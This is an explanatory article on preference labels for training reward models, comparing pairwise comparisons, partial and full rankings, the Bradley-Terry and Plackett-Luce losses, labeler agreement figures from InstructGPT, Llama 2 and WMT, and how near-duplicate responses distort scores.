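# Pairwise comparisons, K-way rankings and listwise labels in preference data for language models

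## Reward models and the kinds of preference label

Preference data record which of several texts someone judged better. Developers use these records to train language models toward qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or the right amount of detail. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

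A *prompt* is the text a user gives to a language model, and a *response* is one answer to it. Because the model picks its words partly at random, it can give several different responses to the same prompt, so it is easy to produce responses to compare. A *labeler* reads the responses and judges them. Labelers are usually paid contractors, but a language model can also be used. The *reward model* is a second model, fitted to the labelers' judgments, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The *policy* is the language model being trained, which users will eventually talk to. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is the response.

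### From labels to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the pipeline in three steps. First, developers use supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions by having it imitate good example answers. Then they collect preference labels and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the policy responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

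The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors. They used about 13,000 prompts with example answers for the first step, 33,000 prompts with preference labels for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts with no human labels for the third step, reinforcement learning. The reward model replaces the labelers in this third step, so the training signal lacks anything their labels failed to convey.

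A reward model is usually a language model. Engineers replace its final layer, which would choose the next word, with a small one that outputs a single number. The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computing power and partly because training a reward model that large could be unstable.

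The scores are least trustworthy on text unlike anything the labelers saw. For this reason the third step does not simply maximize the score. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $r$ for the reward model, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before the step began. The KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities for responses have drifted apart, and the number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

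*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method uses the same labels and the same statistical model of how labelers choose, so most questions about label formats arise with or without a separate reward model.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Preference labels are mainly useful for tasks where no such check exists.

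### Why labelers compare instead of grading

Annotators use numerical scales inconsistently when they grade texts. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), who needed scores for the strength of emotion in tweets, describe in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* how one annotator may give a text 79 out of 100 while another gives it 62, and either may give it a different score a week later. Comparisons avoid disagreements about the scale because they don't use one. Zhao (2026) also points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that people can often tell which of two answers is safer or more accurate even when they can't say whether one deserves 7.3 or 8.1.

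However, a comparison carries no information about absolute quality. The chosen response may be plainly wrong, just less wrong than the other. Lambert stresses that a reward model can still learn from such a pair if the labeler ordered it correctly.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Preference labels are noisy. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a false answer for sounding confident, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. A rule that the higher-scored response always wins can't account for a label that favors the lower-scored one. Training therefore needs the probability that one response is preferred to another, and nearly everyone calculates it with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

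In its original form each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns strengths into scores that can take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then leaves a formula that contains only the gap between the two scores, $d = r_i - r_j$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(d), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

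$\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds.

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The gap is 1, the odds are $e$ to 1 (about 2.7 to 1), and A has a 73.1% chance of winning. Training then asks how surprising the labeler's actual choice was. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice:

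$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}}).$$

If the labeler picks A, the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. If the labeler picks B, it is $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$. With equal scores, the loss would be 0.693 either way. With A's score 3 higher than B's, the loss would be only 0.049 for a choice of A, but 3.049 for a choice of B.

Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability that the reward model had given to the other outcome. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model gives A a 73.1% chance of winning, so the adjustment is proportional to 0.269 when A wins and 0.731 when B wins. Over many labels on the same pair, these adjustments balance when the predicted probability equals the share of labelers who chose A. A gap of 1 therefore gives the lowest average loss if 73.1% of labelers chose A. But most pairs have only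 one label, so the reward model has to infer how reliable a preference is from similar pairs.

This is logistic regression with score gaps as the input, and it is only as good as its assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four of them:

- preferences are transitive;
- a single number captures them;
- only the gap between scores matters;
- the labels on different pairs are independent of one another.

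It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Transitivity here constrains the probabilities as well as the order of preference. If A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C equally often, each score gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the model requires A to beat C 88.1% of the time. Independence is the assumption that rankings fit least well, because all the pairs in one ranking come from one person's reading of one set of responses. Zhao defends the model because its loss is easy to compute, without claiming that human values are really scalar or logistic.

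### Only differences within a prompt count

Scores of 102 and 101 give exactly the same 73.1% as scores of 2 and 1. Nothing in the loss favors one pair of numbers over the other. The shift can even vary from prompt to prompt: add any amount $c(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$, and it cancels in the subtraction,

$$\left(r(x,y_1)+c(x)\right)-\left(r(x,y_2)+c(x)\right) = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

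Stretching the scores is another matter. Doubling them to 4 and 2 doubles the gap and raises the probability to 88.1%.

When labels only compare responses to the same prompt, the zero point of a reward model's scores can vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. A poem that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily a better answer than a response to a coding question that scores 1. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the general condition that scores can be compared meaningfully only between items connected by similar training comparisons. For this reason, researchers judge a reward model mainly by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the share of pairs kept out of training in which the labeler's choice also gets the higher score.

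The arbitrary zero does little harm to the policy. In the third step of the pipeline, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Developers still tend to fix the level before reinforcement learning, because steadier rewards make training easier. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one constant so that the answers written by their labelers averaged zero. This sets the overall level but doesn't change the differences in level between prompts.

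### One prompt, four responses, five kinds of label

Suppose a labeler would rank four responses to a prompt as A, B, C, D, from best to worst. Four responses make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. How many of these six preferences the developer learns depends on what they ask the labeler.

| Label | The labeler's answer | Pairs settled | Pairs left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair (A and B shown) | A is better than B | A>B | AC, AD, BC, BD, CD |
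| Best of four | A is best | A>B, A>C, A>D | BC, BD, CD |
| Ordered top two | A is first, B is second | A>B, A>C, A>D, B>C, B>D | CD |
| Best and worst | A is best, D is worst | A>B, A>C, A>D, B>D, C>D | BC |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | all six | none |

The middle three are partial rankings, which fix only some of the order. Marking the best and the worst is the basis of best-worst scaling, a survey method older than language models. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez list the five pairs in that row in their own example with four items. An ordered top two also settles five pairs, but it leaves the two weakest responses unordered, while marking the best and the worst leaves the middle two unordered. Which gap matters more depends on whether the reward model will mostly be used to distinguish good responses from very good ones or to identify bad ones.

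Partial labels cover a smaller share of the pairs when there are more than four responses. With $K$ responses, picking the best settles $K-1$ pairs, an ordered top two or a best-and-worst label settles $2K-3$, and a full ranking settles all $K(K-1)/2$. At $K=9$ these counts are 8, 15 and 36, so a best-and-worst label covers about 42% of the pairs, down from about 83% at $K=4$.

A settled pair may still be in the wrong order. A labeler who must produce a full ranking has to place C above or below D even with no preference between them, and the resulting pair looks like any other in the data. A best-and-worst label avoids this problem when B and C are the close pair, because it leaves them unordered.

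Comparing four responses in six separate pairs can reveal contradictions that a ranking would hide. The six answers can form 64 patterns, only 24 of which correspond to an order of the four responses. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A developer can take these cycles as a sign of close calls or careless work. A ranking doesn't record them because the labeler has to resolve any contradictions before answering.

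### The question and the loss are separate choices

Rankings from labelers can be used to train a reward model with either a pairwise or a listwise loss. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses, then trained on every pair implied by each ranking, using the Bradley-Terry loss. This approach is called splitting, or rank breaking. They could instead have kept each ranking whole and used a listwise loss based on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to full orders. With only two responses, the two models are identical, so both approaches give the same loss.

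Pairwise labels involve the same decision. Many labelers also mark on a scale how much better the winner is. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-step scale, from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but then, as Lambert recounts, reduced each mark to a winner and a loser for training. Meta's Llama 2 team kept some of the extra information by subtracting a margin $m$ from the score gap inside the loss, so that a clearer preference requires a wider gap. If a labeler rated the winner 5 out of 5 and the loser 2, the margin is 3. With the earlier scores of 2 and 1, the ordinary loss is 0.313, and the margin raises it to $-\log\sigma(1-3) = 2.127$. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains from it.

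People use "listwise" for both data and losses, which blurs the distinction between them. If a developer switches from pairs under a Bradley-Terry loss to rankings under a Plackett-Luce loss and gets a better reward model, they can't tell which change helped. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, held the rankings fixed and varied only the loss. They proved that, if rewards are linear in fixed features and labelers rank as the Plackett-Luce model assumes, the estimates from both losses converge on the true reward, and the listwise loss uses a large sample more efficiently.

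## Why labelers are shown more than two responses, and how well they rank them

Pairs are the simplest label to collect, and a reward model can learn from them alone. But some teams showed labelers four or more responses at once, hoping to get more comparisons from the same amount of reading. The gain depends on how long the texts are and how reliably people can rank a longer list.

### What each team asked for, and why

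Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to pick the best of four responses. The tasks were to continue a passage of fiction in a happy or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The OpenAI researchers reasoned that since a labeler has to read and understand the prompt anyway, comparing more responses makes better use of that effort. They had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but these had the usual inconsistency of such scales and made it hard to tell good labelers from bad ones. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass the checks with a simple strategy. The ratings also drifted during training, as labelers adjusted to the changing responses.

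A year later, Stiennon and several of the same colleagues returned to pairwise comparisons for another summarization project. Ouyang and colleagues then had labelers rank four to nine responses for InstructGPT "to speed up comparison collection".

How much reading a labeler saves by judging several responses to the same prompt varies a lot with the task. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives average text lengths for several preference datasets in tokens (words or parts of words). In OpenAI's summarization data, the prompt averages 336 tokens and the response 35, so a labeler who sees four summaries instead of two reads about 476 tokens instead of 406, only 17% more. In OpenAI's WebGPT data, the prompt is a question averaging 48 tokens and the response is an answer averaging 189. A labeler who sees four answers instead of two reads about 804 tokens instead of 426, nearly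 twice as many.

Chat prompts are often short, so ranking several responses to the same prompt saves little prompt reading. Half of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training data had 64 tokens or fewer. Ranking still reduces how much labelers read, because the labeler reads each response once and the developer uses it in several pairs. To judge all six pairs of four responses separately, labelers would have to read each response three times.

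Meta's Llama 2 team chose pairs, mainly to maximize the diversity of their prompts, and left other formats for future work. Eight responses can make four pairs on four different prompts, or two rankings of four on two prompts. Meta's annotators also had to write each prompt before judging the two answers, which took more effort than reading an existing one. Ziegler and colleagues' reasoning would therefore favor more responses per prompt, but the Llama 2 team preferred to put the effort into new prompts. To make the two answers differ, the team drew them from two versions of the model and varied how randomly the words were chosen. Annotators had to pick one answer and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way.

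Anthropic's 2022 data also consist of pairs. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, the researchers kept a comparison only if the labeler's preference was stronger than the weakest level they could choose, and they included no ties.

Pairs are still common in more recent work. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, users vote between two models' answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a paper on learning from users' comparisons of answers, also uses pairwise preferences, including Anthropic's data and Nvidia's 2025 HelpSteer3 collection. It is harder to tell what the leading developers ask of their own contractors in 2026. Even *Decoding Alignment* bases its account of Anthropic's filtering on a paper then three years old.

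### How a labeler ranked responses for InstructGPT

InstructGPT's labelers rated each response individually before ranking the responses, according to the appendix of Ouyang and colleagues. They saw the prompt with a single response and rated the response's overall quality from 1 to 7. On the same page, they answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response failed to follow the instruction, gave harmful advice or contained violent content.

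Labelers rank the responses on a later page, which shows the responses and a column for each rank, from best to worst. They put each response into a column. Two responses can share a column, and the researchers encouraged such ties when the responses seemed about equally good.

They dropped the tied pairs before training. Suppose a labeler puts A first, B and C together in second place, and D and E together in last place. Five responses make ten pairs, and dropping B–C and D–E leaves eight for training. This loses little if the tied responses are close in quality. Meta's annotators had to choose even when they were unsure, and the results suggest that such labels are weak. The Llama 2 reward model for helpfulness agreed with 80.7% of the "significantly better" choices in its own test set, but with only 54.7% of the choices in the lowest category, where chance would give 50%.

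A ranking doesn't by itself contain a larger share of close calls than separate pairs do. If all the responses come from the same model, two responses from a list of nine differ in quality as much, on average, as two sampled on their own. But the labeler has to judge all 36 pairs in the list in one sitting.

Rating the responses first probably makes ranking them easier, since the labeler has already studied and scored each one. The ranking can also add distinctions that the ratings lack, because with nine responses and only seven grades, at least two responses must share a grade. A ninth response adds up to eight pairs to the data, but the labeler must also take the time to read another text and complete another form. "Speeding up" here means getting more pairs per response, and a single ranking could still take a long time.

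Labelers also needed to know which criterion to put first, because one response can be more helpful than another but less truthful. Ouyang and colleagues told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Two careful labelers with different priorities could rank the same responses differently.

### Merging several people's rankings

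*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAssistant, a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers built an open dataset of conversations. They wrote most of the replies as well as ranking them. To rank, a volunteer dragged two or more replies to the same message into order. The volunteer could also mark all the replies as factually incorrect, which supplies some of the absolute judgment that a ranking lacks. The guidelines told volunteers to read every reply, not to rank by length, and to place a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below a correct one but above a false one.

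Because people's preferences vary so much, the organizers had several volunteers rank the same replies independently. They then merged the rankings with a variant of *ranked pairs*, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. For each pair of replies, they counted how many volunteers preferred each one. They added these majorities to the merged order one at a time, strongest first, and skipped any that would create a cycle with those already added.

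Suppose three of seven volunteers rank the replies A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Five of the seven prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A, so the majorities form a cycle even though each volunteer gave a consistent order. The organizers first add the two larger majorities, A over B and B over C. Adding C over A would complete the cycle, so they skip it. The merged ranking is A, B, C, which puts A above C even though four of the seven volunteers preferred C.

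The merged order doesn't show this. A developer who trains on it gets a consistent ranking but loses the vote counts, from which a reward model could learn how certain each preference is. Keeping the individual rankings would preserve that information, but the training data would then contain contradictory labels.

### How often labelers agree

Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement by having five different labelers answer 5% of their questions. Two of the authors also labeled 100 of these questions. Two people picking at random from four responses would match 25% of the time. On the happy continuations, the two authors matched each other 62% of the time, two hired labelers matched 38% of the time, and an author and a hired labeler matched 44% of the time. On the Reddit summaries, the same pairings matched 61%, 46% and 38% of the time.

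These numbers come from a table in the appendix. The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement rates between authors and hired labelers, so one of the two must be a mistake. In both versions, the authors agreed with the labelers between 38% and 46% of the time.

InstructGPT's rates look much higher. Its training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite 73% between the researchers in the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues, which used pairs. But with two options, random choices already match half the time. A common correction is the statistic $\kappa$ (kappa), which measures how far agreement rises above chance as a share of the possible rise:

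$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

The table applies it to both kinds of choice. For the pairs it takes chance agreement to be 50%, which ignores ties.

| Who chose | Options | Chance | Agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: two authors, continuations | 4 | 25% | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: two authors, summaries | 4 | 25% | 61% | 0.48 |
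| Ziegler and colleagues: two hired labelers, continuations | 4 | 25% | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: two hired labelers, summaries | 4 | 25% | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: two researchers | 2 | 50% | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT: two training labelers | 2 | 50% | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT: two held-out labelers | 2 | 50% | 77.3% | 0.55 |

Measured by $\kappa$, the researchers who labeled data for the 2019 paper agreed with one another about as well as InstructGPT's training labelers. But $\kappa$ doesn't make choices between two responses fully comparable with choices among four. If one response is 5.1 times as strong as each of its rivals in the Bradley-Terry model, it beats a single rival 83.6% of the time, and two labelers who choose independently agree $0.836^2 + 0.164^2$, or about 72.6%, of the time. With three such rivals, and labelers choosing in proportion to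 strength, the best response wins $5.1/8.1$, or 63%, of the time, and two labelers agree only 44% of the time. $\kappa$ therefore falls from 0.45 to 0.26, even though the labelers are just as careful.

The similarity of the responses also affects agreement. Ziegler and colleagues often had to compare samples from a single model, which can be nearly equal in quality, and the Llama 2 team found that annotators agreed more when the two responses were more distinct. It is therefore safer to compare agreement rates within one project. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers clearly agreed with one another less than the researchers did on the same task. Ouyang and colleagues screened their training labelers, partly by how well their rankings matched the researchers', with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement on comparisons. But screening can't fully explain their higher agreement rates, because the held-out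 group wasn't screened and agreed even more.

High agreement doesn't prove that labels are good, either. In the 2019 project, labelers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the posts, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copying, a fast way to judge accuracy. Labelers who share a shortcut like this will agree with one another, and the reward model will learn the shortcut.

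### Five-way rankings in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have been asking people to rank machine-written text for much longer. Since 2006, competing systems at WMT, an annual evaluation campaign, have translated the same texts and human judges have compared the results. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2016) recall in *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* that the judges first scored translations on five-point scales. The scores were inconsistent and hard to combine, so in 2007 the organizers introduced rankings. Judges usually saw five translations at once, which gives ten pairs. The organizers also tried longer and shorter lists, and thought five was a good compromise between efficiency and reliability. The change helped at first. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites a 2007 comparison in which rankings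 gave better agreement than scores, both between judges and when the same judge repeated a task.

Agreement was still modest. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) analyzed the rankings from the 2010 campaign. A judge could prefer either translation in a pair or rank them equal, so chance agreement was set at one third. Across eight language pairs, $\kappa$ averaged 0.494 between judges and 0.654 for the same judge on a repeated comparison. Two judges gave the same verdict about 66% of the time, and judges repeated their own verdict about 77% of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because the organizers had mixed a human translation in with the machine ones, and it is easier to agree that the human translation is better. In the pooled data, leaving out those comparisons lowers $\kappa$ between judges from 0.487 to 0.439.

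Agreement also fell as sentences got longer. Without the human translations, agreement was reasonably high only for sentences of up to ten words, while the median sentence had twenty words. Bojar and colleagues recommended showing fewer translations at once or splitting long sentences into shorter segments.

By 2016 the organizers were looking for a replacement. The 2016 review lists three problems: low agreement, the enormous amount of annotator time needed, and the difficulty of covering many systems. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) gives the third as the reason for the change, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and 20 systems form 190 pairs. The alternative was *direct assessment*, in which a judge sees one translation at a time and scores it from 0 to 100.

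The organizers ran both methods that year. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, report that judges completed 32,499 five-way rankings and took an average of 5 minutes and 12 seconds per set of three. That is about 104 seconds per ranking, or 10 seconds for each of its ten pairs. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, found that the two methods put the systems in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.997 for seven language pairs. Graham estimated that direct assessment could take half the annotation time or less, but called the comparison unfair because the organizers had merged identical translations for the rankings and not for the scores.

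Graham's estimate of 2.5 hours for 500 translations comes to 18 seconds each, against about 21 seconds per translation in a five-way ranking. This is a rough comparison between different groups of judges. Ranking should save some time, since a judge reads the source sentence and the human translation only once for all five candidates. If it was no faster per translation, putting the five in order probably took the time saved. These figures can't show whether ranking is faster than comparing separate pairs, because nobody in the trial did the latter.

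Direct assessment became the official method the following year. The decision has limited relevance to reward models, because WMT's organizers wanted to rank whole systems, and a judge's errors average out over hundreds of translations. A reward model learns from individual responses, most of which get only one label, so errors in single judgments matter more. Its developer also doesn't need to compare every model with every other, so the number of competing systems isn't a problem.

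The complaint about low agreement does carry over, and it persisted after the campaigns moved on from rankings. Koehn (2025), in *20 Years of WMT*, still describes human evaluation as struggling with agreement between annotators, after the campaigns had tried rankings, 100-point scores and detailed error marking. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) reported that judges did not agree especially well even when asked only which of two translations was better, and that the same judge was often inconsistent when shown the same pair twice. Some of the noise in five-way rankings must therefore come from the difficulty of judging text at all.

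The campaigns have since moved toward closer reading. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* describes the 2025 campaign's use of *error span annotation*, in which annotators mark the faulty stretches of a translation and then score it. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compares three methods: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and simply choosing the better of two. The simple choice produced many ties, and its coarse scale made small differences hard to detect. Marking errors side by side gave more consistent judgments between translations than marking them one at a time. This gives some support to InstructGPT's procedure, in which labelers examined each response in detail before ranking them all, although the experiment involved only two texts at once.

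### How long the list can be

Survey designers often advise against asking people to rank more than about seven items. InstructGPT's longest lists exceeded that limit, but the number of items is a poor guide to how hard language model responses are to rank. A survey item may be a few words long, while a response can run to several paragraphs that the labeler has to remember while reading the others. Four long essays may well be harder to rank than nine one-line answers. WMT's judges agreed poorly even on five translations of a twenty-word sentence. They agreed much more on the yes-or-no judgments of short phrases that WMT tried in 2008, and the 2016 review attributes this very high agreement partly to the phrases' length.

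The order of responses on the screen could also affect the ranking, since a labeler might favor the first response they read or be tired by the last. WMT's organizers displayed the translations in random order, and Ziegler and colleagues did the same in their final comparisons of models. Over many labels, random order stops any one model from benefiting, but it doesn't correct individual rankings. If a tired labeler misplaces one response in a list of nine, the mistake can affect up to eight pairs, whereas a mistake on a pair labeled separately affects only that pair.

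To find out how long a list labelers can rank reliably, researchers would need to give comparable labelers the same responses, some as separate pairs and some as rankings of four, seven or nine. They could then have labelers repeat part of the task and count how often they reversed their judgments. The agreement rates from InstructGPT and WMT can't replace this experiment, because Ouyang and colleagues give one average for each group of labelers, with no breakdown by list length, and WMT's judges compared single sentences.

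## The Plackett-Luce model of a full ranking

To train on a whole ranking, a developer needs a formula for its probability, like the one the Bradley-Terry model provides for a single pair. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and nine responses in 362,880. The Plackett-Luce model gives each possible ranking a probability, using only one score per response.

### Choosing the best, again and again

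The model starts from a rule for single choices that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) states Luce's axiom as follows: the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available. It follows that each item has a positive strength, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total strength on offer. If the strength of response $i$ is $e^{r_i}$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing it from a set $S$ is

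$$P(i \text{ is best in } S) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}.$$

Machine learning researchers call this formula the softmax. The model builds a ranking by using the softmax to choose the best response, removing that response, and repeating the process with the rest until one remains. The statistician Robin Plackett arrived at the same model separately in *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975), which defined probabilities for every order of a set of objects and applied them to voting at elections. Economists and market researchers also use the model, and Stata's manual lists their names for it, the rank-ordered logit and the exploded logit.

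Let $r_1$ be the score of the response in first place, $r_2$ the score of the one in second place, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of its $K-1$ choices:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left[\log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j} - r_k\right].$$

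With $K=2$ there is only one choice, and its probability is $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, or $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. This is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose the reward model gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their strengths are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. A comes first with probability $7.389/11.107 = 0.665$. With A removed, B beats C with probability $2.718/3.718 = 0.731$. The order A, B, C therefore has probability $0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$. Its loss is 0.721, with 0.408 from the first choice and 0.313 from the second.

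If the scores were all equal, each of the six orders would have probability 1/6 and the loss would be 1.792. This baseline rises quickly with list length, to 3.178 for four responses and 12.802 for nine, so it makes little sense to compare average losses between datasets with different list lengths.

Under the Plackett-Luce model, the ranking of any subset of the items follows the same formula with the same scores, as *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) notes. In the example, A is above B in three of the six orders, and the probabilities of those orders add up to 0.731, which is also the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B. A developer can therefore fit one set of scores to pairs, lists of four and lists of nine together. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) points out that this property also makes it irrelevant whether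 someone ranked only these items or ranked a longer list from which others were later dropped.

### What each ranking does to the scores

At each stage, a training step raises the score of the chosen response in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other remaining response in proportion to its own probability. For the order A, B, C in the example, the adjustments are:

| Response | First choice | Second choice | Total |
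|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.335 | already removed | +0.335 |
| B | −0.245 | +0.269 | +0.024 |
| C | −0.090 | −0.269 | −0.359 |

B's score barely changes because the effects of losing to A and beating C nearly cancel out. If the labeler had given the opposite order (C, B, A), the loss would have been 3.721 and the totals would have been much larger, at +0.910 for C, +0.486 for B and −1.396 for A.

In general, write $p_k(i)$ for the probability that the response in place $i$ wins the $k$-th choice. The total push on its score is

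$$-\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial r_i} = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{i} p_k(i) \quad \text{for } i < K,$$

and $-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} p_k(K)$ for the response in last place. A response in the middle goes down at every stage before its own and up when its turn comes. The last response only ever goes down.

This makes the loss asymmetric. When five responses have equal scores, the pushes on those scores from first place to last are +0.800, +0.550, +0.217, −0.283 and −1.283. The loss pushes the last response down more than it pushes the first one up because the last has lost four choices, while the first has won only one.

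### The noise behind the model

The same probabilities can be derived from what economists call a random utility model, in which the labeler's impression of each response is its true score plus random noise, and the labeler ranks the responses by these impressions. If the noise is independent across responses and follows the Gumbel distribution, for which $P(\text{noise} \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$, the rankings have exactly the Plackett-Luce probabilities.

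The proof is easiest to follow with alarm clocks. A Gumbel variable equals $-\log E$, where $E$ is a random waiting time from the exponential distribution with mean 1. The noisy impression of response $i$ is then

$$r_i - \log E_i = -\log\left(E_i / e^{r_i}\right),$$

so the highest impression belongs to the response with the shortest value of $E_i/e^{r_i}$. This value is itself an exponential waiting time, for a clock that rings at rate $e^{r_i}$. The probability that clock $i$ rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

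$$\int_0^\infty e^{r_i} \exp\left(-t \sum_j e^{r_j}\right) dt = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once the first clock has rung, the time left on each of the others has the same distribution as if it had just started. The same rule therefore gives the probability that each remaining clock rings next and takes second place, and so on down the list.

Yellott (1977) showed in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that Gumbel noise is not the only independent noise that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs. Once people also choose among three items, however, only the Gumbel distribution satisfies Luce's Choice Axiom. A developer who moves from pairs to rankings therefore makes a stronger assumption about labelers' errors.

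How much the choice of Gumbel noise matters depends on what it is compared with. Suppose A beats each of B and C in 80% of pairwise comparisons, and B and C are even. Gumbel noise puts A first in 66.7% of three-way rankings, and independent normal noise with the same pair probabilities puts A first in about 68.7%. This difference of two percentage points would be hard to detect in noisy labels, so the exact shape of the noise is probably a minor concern. Assuming that the noise is independent across responses can cause much larger errors.

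### Near-duplicate responses

Economists call Luce's axiom *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, use an example about pets to show why it fails for text. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so the responses "dog" and "cat" have equal scores. If we add "feline" with the same score, the model gives each response a one-third chance of coming first. The predicted share of people choosing "dog" therefore falls from a half to a third, even though people who prefer dogs have no reason to switch.

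Near-duplicates are common in preference data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, so the same answer appears in several wordings.

Duplicate responses can reverse the order of the scores when the labeler only picks the best response. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, and the list contains two versions of the popular answer. Its supporters split evenly between the versions, so the three responses win 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. A reward model that matches these shares scores the unpopular answer above each version of the popular one by $\log(4/3) = 0.288$. With one version of each answer, it would correctly score the popular one higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$.

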